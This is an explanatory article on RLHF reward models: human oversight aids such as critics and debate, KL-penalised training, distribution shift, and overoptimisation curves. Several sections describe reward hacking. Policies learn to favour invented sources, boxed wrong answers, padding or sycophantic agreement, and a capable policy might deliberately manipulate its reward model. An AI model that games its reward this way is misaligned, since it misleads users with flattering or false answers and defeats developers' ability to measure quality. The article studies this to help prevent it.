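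In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained such a critic, called CriticGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the edited code. CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF on these rankings, but the contractors could tell which critiques had caught the inserted bug because they already knew where it was.

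On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The human writers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The model also reported more imaginary bugs than they did. Contractors who edited the model's critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model.

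McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic identified a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have influenced their ratings. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors that the original labellers had missed.

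Another approach is to ask people to judge only the cases where the model's confidence is low. The fact-checking model built by Jain and colleagues was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people search results and quotations as well raised it to 91.3%.

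Showing people the model's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could remove the benefit of having a person involved. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments also improved with practice, and eventually even the bare evidence stopped helping them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected AI-suggested labels were more accurate if they viewed AI less favourably, because they let fewer errors through.

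### When the assistant is wrong

Assistance can fail even when people know that the model makes mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. A language model answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always copying its answer. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

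More time did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Those who also received research suggestions from the model were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. The research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

These results conflict with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that part of the gain probably came from people who already knew answers that the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

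In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent is trying to expose it. They often compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The table shows how often people were right before and after hearing the arguments.

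| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology claims, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology claims, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

For the COVID-19 results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views. When people began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time. The adviser harmed people with mainstream views most, lowering their overall accuracy from 63% to 56%.

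The science and technology results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose unfamiliar topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, which explains the low starting accuracy in the debate group. Debate helped, but people still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

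Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments with debate had mixed results. Debate usually helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, because they could quote from it. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Many researchers see people's limited ability to judge answers as the main obstacle to using human feedback on systems more capable than their overseers. McAleese and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of RLHF and argue that models will keep improving while human intelligence will not. They also give the main reason for optimism, RLHF's founding assumption that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Both views can be right, since checking a proof may be far easier than discovering it and still be beyond most people.

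The optimistic view has the strongest support where people can check an answer against something definite. People could recognise a backflip even if they could not have programmed one, contractors could confirm bugs once the critic had pointed them out, and fact-checkers did better when they had relevant quotations. The pessimistic view has more support where judges lacked background knowledge, as with the law and medicine questions, or had only a few minutes to read a long text or program.

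A labeller needs only one valid criticism to reject an answer, but approving it means trusting that nobody has missed an error. A critic that finds no fault may be right, or it may miss the same errors as the model it is checking. Debate gives an opponent a reason to look harder, but it depends on human judges finding true arguments more persuasive than false ones. Carro and colleagues found that in groups of like-minded judges, a minority with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

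People may also be able to contribute knowledge without knowing the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes this for tasks beyond any single expert, using labels that only rule out an option. For example, if each question has four options, an expert could eliminate one wrong option at random. If a model picks the eliminated option on 10% of questions, it probably picks each of the other two wrong options about as often, which would put its accuracy at about 70%. The experts don't need to know the right answer, but they must be right about what they rule out. Such labels also suit multiple choice better than open-ended writing.

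All these tests need questions whose answers somebody already knows, because otherwise researchers couldn't score the judges. Researchers therefore ask non-experts to oversee a model and check their decisions against experts or a trusted source. This is a reasonable stand-in for people overseeing a system that knows more than any expert, but some human can still recognise the mistakes the model makes in these tests.

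Better judgements also have to produce a better policy. Training separate models with and without the critic was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the policy. They pointed out that this could be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which the policy could then learn to exploit instead.

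## How does training carry the model away from the reward model's data?

Even if every label were correct, a reward model would have learned only from the answers that labellers judged. Training then shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the standard objective rewards both in the same way.

### Why overrated answers gain the most

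That objective is the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, and r(y) for the answer's proxy reward. The sycophancy example in the previous section relied on a formula for the best policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

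E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The policy π*, a "tilted" version of the reference policy, is also a common target outside language. For example, *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) starts from it to train image generators.

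Now split the proxy reward into the true reward and an error, e(y), which is positive when the reward model overrates the answer:

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(true reward/β) · exp(e(y)/β)

Without the last factor, this is the policy that a perfect reward model would produce. The last factor depends only on the error and grows exponentially with it. With β at 0.5, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds by 7.4, and overrating it by three points multiplies them by about 400. Underrating an answer usually does less harm, because the answer becomes rarer and the policy loses only what that answer would have added.

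### How one bad answer takes over

Suppose the reference policy gives one of three answers to a question: a vague one, a useful one, or one that supports its claims with invented sources. The reward model scores the vague and useful answers correctly. But it wasn't trained on any answers with invented sources, and answers with sources are usually good, so it gives the third answer the highest score.

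| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 0.001 | 5 | −2 |

The formula gives the best policy for any β. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and more drift.

| β | Probability of fabricated answer | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean true reward if all scores were correct |
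|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 5.8 | 4.51 | −1.68 | 0.76 |

With β at 2, training helps, because most of the probability that leaves the vague answer goes to the useful one. With β at 1, the fabricated answer is common enough to cancel nearly all of the gain. With β at 0.5, the fabricated answer makes up 88% of what the policy writes, yet the mean proxy reward is 15 times its starting value, so a developer watching only that number would think the run had gone well. The last column shows that the weakest penalty would give the best policy if the scores were correct, so a weak penalty does no harm by itself.

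Labellers would probably never have seen the answer that now dominates. If one of them ranked nine of the reference policy's answers to this question, the chance that the fabricated answer was among them would be under 1%. The reward model could still learn about invented sources from other prompts. If one answer in a thousand contained them across all prompts, a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, with four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, would include roughly 130 to 300 examples. Flaws that are rarer than this, or that look different from prompt to prompt, are more dangerous.

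### How far is a nat?

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, gives a feel for the scale of KL divergence. Its divergence from the reference policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, we rank the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

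The formula is for cases where no two answers tie, and ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula gives. The table lists the formula's values alongside the results of best-of-n sampling on the three-answer example.

| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Chance of choosing the fabricated answer | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.75 |
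| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 0.95 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | −0.90 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | over 99.9% | −2.00 |

Beyond small values of n, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. Ziegler and colleagues held one experiment at 8 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 8,000 answers. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, but the KL-penalised optimum has no such cap. With β at 0.5, it makes the fabricated answer 883 times as likely, and with a higher score or a smaller β, a rarer answer's probability could rise by a larger factor.

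In this example, true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Experiments that plot gold reward against KL divergence can test whether real models behave the same way.

### Does a real training run get that far?

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. A real run stops earlier, and the algorithm can reinforce only the answers it samples. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied which answers gain probability during training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their simplest setting, where answers share no features, the push on each answer equals its current probability times how far its score exceeds the average. At the start of training in the three-answer example, the useful answer gets a push 44 times as strong as the fabricated one does, even though the fabricated answer has a higher score.

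Shang and colleagues proved that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers barely change the outcome of a run of limited length, even if the algorithm could take every possible answer into account at each step. But the guarantee covers only answers below a probability threshold, which shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. A short run may therefore improve the policy before the fabricated answer becomes common, while a longer run against the same reward model makes the policy worse.

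A language model can also come to give an answer more probability because similar answers score well, as the same paper's equations show. Training that rewards accurate citations may therefore make invented ones more common too, long before the policy has sampled many of them. Training can reach a fault that comes in degrees, such as padding, even more easily, because at each step the policy samples slightly longer answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

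Errors in the reward model can even help training. Shang and colleagues showed that training can stall for a long time around mediocre answers that are more probable than the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives those answers low scores steers the policy past them. The damage from an error therefore depends on where the policy starts and how long it trains, as well as the error's size.

### Answers, prompts and conversation histories

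Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that training itself causes the shift in answers. A stronger KL penalty slows this shift.

Prompts change with how people use the model. A reward model trained on requests from early users may later have to score answers about new software, in other languages or on specialist subjects. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this shift, because it compares two policies' answers to the same prompts. Even an unchanged policy could receive prompts that the labelled data didn't cover.

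*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) treats writing as a series of decisions, in which the model chooses each token based on the prompt and what it has written so far, but its formal account covers a single exchange. In a longer conversation, the policy's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, and the user's next message responds to them. If training makes the policy ask more clarifying questions, for example, its second replies will follow histories that were rare in the labelled data, even if users open with the same requests. An AI agent's earlier actions also change the files and web pages it reads later.

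Drift in the policy's replies adds up over a conversation. If users respond to any given history as they did before, the KL divergence of the whole conversation is the sum of the average divergences of the replies. Suppose training makes a typical reply eight times as likely as before, a divergence of about 2.1 nats. Over five replies, the divergence is about 10.4 nats, and a typical conversation is about 33,000 times as likely as before. A reward model that scores only the final reply still receives the earlier text, which is unlike its training data, as context.

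### Would unlimited labels on the old answers be enough?

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model fitted to the reference policy's answers can score later answers incorrectly even with unlimited labels. They assume that the reward model can't reproduce human judgement exactly, so the version that best fits the reference policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits answers the policy writes later.

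For example, suppose answers improve with length up to 400 words and then get worse, but all the labelled answers are under 200 words. Suppose also that the reward model can represent only a straight-line relationship between length and quality. More labels will give a more precise estimate of the line's slope, but the line will still rise beyond 400 words, so training against it will keep making answers longer.

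Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a policy that chooses points on a plane and a reward model with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points from the initial policy well, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly as training changed the policy. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

A reward model that could represent human judgement exactly would learn the right scores everywhere, and so avoid this problem, if it had unlimited labels covering every kind of answer. Large neural networks can represent human judgement more closely than the toy experiment's four hidden units can, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. But developers have limited labels, and even a very flexible network has to extrapolate to answers that its training data doesn't contain.

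### How much accuracy do reward models lose?

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made early direct measurements in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model trained on English texts and summaries and translated its test data into French, Spanish and German. They translated the texts (the prompts) and the summaries (the answers) separately, so they could compare a shift in prompts with a shift in answers. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices were right.

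| Test data | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| English texts and summaries | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated texts, English summaries | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English texts, translated summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated texts and summaries | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the texts did, and it left the model overconfident. In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. Accuracy fell faster than confidence when they made a few changes to the summaries, but the two matched again after many changes because confidence fell as well. Answers slightly outside the training data may therefore be more dangerous than obvious nonsense, because the reward model scores them wrongly with high confidence. Policies trained under a KL penalty are likely to write such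 answers. But neither translation nor random word changes resemble the way reinforcement learning changes a policy, so the exact losses are a poor guide to a real run.

Newer reward models are more accurate on standard tests but can still be fragile. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the questions and answers in RewardBench, a widely used test, in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos and renaming variables in code. The accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat, from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning, and from 70.6% to 54.1% on difficult chat questions, where guessing would score 50%.

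Some of these changes were deliberately confusing, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points. In the original math test, every correct solution put its result in a box and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The reward models had evidently relied partly on the format, so a policy trained against such a model could raise its score by boxing a wrong answer.

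The October 2026 paper *Divergent Paths* tests something closer to policy drift. It trains a reward model to separate AI agents' successful attempts at a task from their failures, then applies it to attempts by a language model absent from the training data. The chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure was about 0.86 for models in the training data. For an unfamiliar model, it averaged 0.795 when the training data came from one other model and 0.835 when it came from two. But on unfamiliar sets of tasks, the trained reward model did no better than one built on an untrained encoder, regardless of how many models had supplied its data.

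This seems to contradict the translation experiment, in which new answers did more harm than new prompts. But translating a text leaves its subject unchanged, while a new set of tasks can require different skills and have different signs of success. A reward model may therefore score answers accurately when the writers and wording are unfamiliar, yet still fail on new kinds of tasks.

All these experiments apply a reward model to data from outside its own training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured the errors during training. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using a much larger model as a judge to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They also checked every answer against the answer key but did not use the result as a reward. Across 25,600 of the small model's answers, the judge's calibration error was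 0.074, about half that of a conventional judge built on the same underlying model. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed stable throughout the run.

This is good evidence that drift need not ruin a reward model, although the run lasted only 100 steps, each problem had a definite answer, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge. The judge did become overconfident where accurate feedback mattered most. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

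### Why a low error can still produce a bad policy

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. In the three-answer example, if labellers compared random pairs of different answers from the reference policy, the reward model would rank 99.5% of the pairs correctly, because fewer than one pair in 200 would include the fabricated answer. Yet training against this reward model with β at 0.5 produces a policy with a mean true reward of −1.68, compared with 0.76 if the scores were correct.

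Ackermann and colleagues cite a general result of this kind from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and co-authors, 2025). Under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, meaning one that does much worse than the best available policy.

An average over the training data weights each error by how common the answer is. In the example, the fabricated answer has a frequency of 0.001 and an error of 7 points, so the mean squared error is 0.001 × 7² = 0.049. If that answer were a thousand times rarer, then with β at 0.5 its proxy reward would have to rise by only 3.5 points for it to take over the policy as before. The mean squared error would fall to about 0.0001, but the trained policy would be just as bad. By repeating this step, we can make the training error as small as we like without improving the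 policy.

Low training error is enough when the labelled data covers the answers that matter. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, state this as a bound:

|mean proxy reward − mean true reward| ≤ C · √(mean squared training error)

The gap between the mean proxy reward and the mean true reward, both taken over the trained policy's answers, is at most C times the square root of the training error. C measures coverage, and C² is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability in the labelled data. If training has changed nothing, C is 1. In the example with β at 0.5, C is about 28 and the square root of the training error is 0.22, so the bound is 6.2. The actual gap is also 6.2, so the bound can be almost exact.

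This limits regret, because training can select a worse policy over the best one only if the reward model overrates the worse policy or underrates the best one. Each error is at most that policy's C times the square root of the training error. A low training error therefore guarantees a good result if C is small for both policies. For that, the labelled data has to include the sort of answers that the trained policy ends up writing and the sort that the best policy would write.

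Tang and colleagues also split C into a factor for prompts and a factor for answers, and the two can multiply in the bound. If new prompts triple the possible error and new answers raise it tenfold, the combined error could be 30 times as large.

Every language model meets the condition in theory, because it gives every possible answer some probability, but those probabilities are far too small for this to help in practice. If the rarest answer in the labelled data has probability p, then C can't exceed 1/√p, and a small enough training error guarantees a good policy. But if an answer has 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about one in 10³⁰, which allows C to reach a quadrillion.

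The KL penalty keeps the policy away from such extremes, but the guarantee is still weak because C is always at least exp(KL/2), which is about 55 at 8 nats. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive another bound for a fixed reward model, and this bound grows in proportion to the policy's shift. Both bounds describe the worst case. A reward model that generalises well may do much better, as the judge in the mathematics experiment did.

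Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore only weakly predicts how well a reward model will perform in training. Shang and colleagues gave more weight to the errors most likely to affect the policy. Their adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

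## What does that drift do to the quality of the answers?

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves its answers at first, but if training continues, the answers eventually get worse while their scores keep rising. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does earn higher scores, but the scores no longer measure what the developer wants. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

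### Measuring the rise and fall

The standard measurements come from Gao and colleagues, whose simulation uses a 6-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller. In the main experiment, they kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained proxy reward models of different sizes on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons. They normalised the gold scores so that the policy's average before training was zero and the standard deviation was one.

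They then raised the proxy reward in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO, which they mostly ran without a KL penalty. They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For small changes, doubling the change in a policy roughly quadruples its KL divergence, so d is a more natural measure of distance. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

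best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β take different values for the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α sets the initial improvement and β sets how strongly further drift reduces that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted new results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

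Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). The improvement falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β times that distance. The improvement falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

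Gao and colleagues published their coefficients only as graphs, so the table uses illustrative values: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.18 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
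| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 36 | out of reach | – | 1.06 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.86 |
| 256 | out of reach | – | 0.01 |

With these values, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats of KL divergence and reinforcement learning at 35. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse. One reason is that each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, so the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling it grows only with the logarithm of n. A safe KL divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a slightly higher peak.

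The curves are smooth only because they average over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

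### Why quality rises at first

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error, but later work explains the early part of the curve. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that a policy at distance d can gain at most √2 · σ · d, however good its reward model is.

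Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked out how much of this an imperfect reward model achieves. For the best policy under a KL penalty, and for small d,

gain ≈ A · d + B · d², where A = √2 · σ · (correlation between proxy and true reward)

This has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A reward model whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality therefore starts with 70% of the maximum possible gain. But the correlation does not determine B, which depends on how good the highest-scoring answers are, so two reward models that look equally accurate on ordinary answers can have very different peaks.

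### Larger reward models and larger policies

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant, so nearly all the benefit of a larger reward model came from the fall in β. A small fall in β can have a large effect because the distance to the peak depends exponentially on α/β. In the illustrative example, reducing β from 0.18 to 0.15 moves the peak from 35 nats to 106 and raises it from 1.06 to 1.55. More labels also raised the peak.

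Gao and colleagues also trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and improved less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This result was more surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's flaws sooner.

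Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a study in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. But it also cites experiments in which more capable agents were often better at exploiting badly specified rewards, getting higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their own policies could not do.

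### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Under the standard objective, true quality depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Let t be one divided by that strength, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the formula for the best policy gives

rate of change of mean true reward as t rises = covariance of true reward and proxy reward

The covariance is taken over the answers the policy currently writes. If higher-scoring answers tend to be better, the covariance is positive, and weakening the penalty raises the mean true reward. The mean true reward levels off if scores are unrelated to quality, and falls if higher-scoring answers tend to be worse.

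The three-answer example in the previous section went through this change. Before training, the covariance was 0.20, because the answers differed mainly in whether they were vague or useful. It fell to 0.13 with a penalty strength of 2 and to −0.70 with a strength of 1, where the fabricated answer was so common that a high score usually meant a worse answer.

Random noise in the scores does not normally cause this reversal. Suppose the reward model happens to like certain turns of phrase that have nothing to do with quality. If the true reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then

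expected true reward = score × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise could not explain the fall in their curves. They linked the noise to α because the noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward.

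A reward model can also rely on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Agreement with the user is one example, because users are often right. Rewarding agreement does little harm when the user is right, but when the user is wrong, it leads the trained model to agree instead of correcting the mistake, which makes the answer worse.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their main example is length. A reward model may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra text has become padding, as in the straight-line example in the previous section. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

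### How much of the improvement is just length?

Reward models can give more weight to length than their labellers do. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. When the edit shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time.

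Policies produce longer answers when the reward model favors length. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a fine-tuned model's answers averaged 278 characters, while the answers the reward model scored highest out of 16 averaged 570. Their crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, so the reward model learned at least part of this bias from its labels.

Some of the extra length is useful, though, because a longer summary can cover more of the original post. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people still preferred their largest model's summaries to human-written ones around 65% of the time, down about five percentage points.

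### When a tiny drift is enough

So far, quality has fallen only after the policy has moved some distance, which makes a limit on KL divergence look like a sensible precaution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such a limit offers no guarantee if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. This means that very high scores, though rare, are not rare enough. Formally, for every t > 0,

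exp(t · x) · P(score > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The theorem assumes that the proxy reward depends only on the finished answer, and that its distribution under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, the extreme proxy rewards come from errors, and the mean true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as ε approaches zero.

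For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x³. About one answer in 10¹⁸ then scores above a million. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times raises its mean score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.0003 nats. Almost all its other answers are unchanged, so it is hardly better than before. If the chance were exp(−x) instead, the same increase would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

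The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together. They think the problem is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme.

More encouragingly, they also proved that weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the mean true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution. This happens because the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability is the product of one part that depends on the true reward and another that depends on the error. Because the two are independent, favouring answers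 with large errors doesn't change the average true reward.

Independence between the reward model's errors and true quality is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. Its scores for middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet if a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold and keeps raising it, nearly all the remaining answers are middling ones, so their average quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above the original average.

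The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether real scores are heavy-tailed. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and when the researchers searched for strings with extremely high scores, they found none high enough to cause the problem. This is modest evidence, because they could search only a tiny fraction of possible answers and measured the scores rather than the errors. If the result holds more widely, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed probably came from errors that depend on quality, as Kwa and colleagues suggest.

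### Does quality also fall when people judge it?

Tests with people suggest that the rise and fall is not just a product of the simulated labeller, which is an imperfect substitute for a person.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2020. They trained policies against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with a little training but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One overoptimised policy summarised a post about a broken fridge with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", and used the same odd style for posts about jobs, flatmates and girlfriends. The reward model scored this writing highly, though a labeller would need no expertise to reject it.

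A learned reward model still worked better than a simple formula. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model.

Dubois and colleagues repeated the test for general instructions. They used 10,000 human comparisons for training and had crowdworkers judge the results. As the proxy reward rose, the crowdworkers preferred the trained models' answers more often at first and then less often. A simulation with 13 AI annotators and added label noise produced the same pattern.

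But when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels and judged the results, quality did not fall. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the difference arose partly because GPT-4 contradicted itself much less than people contradicted each other, and noisy labels produce a worse reward model. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since the gold model used by Gao and colleagues labelled every pair consistently and the scores it gave still fell. The models trained on GPT-4's labels may not have reached their peak.

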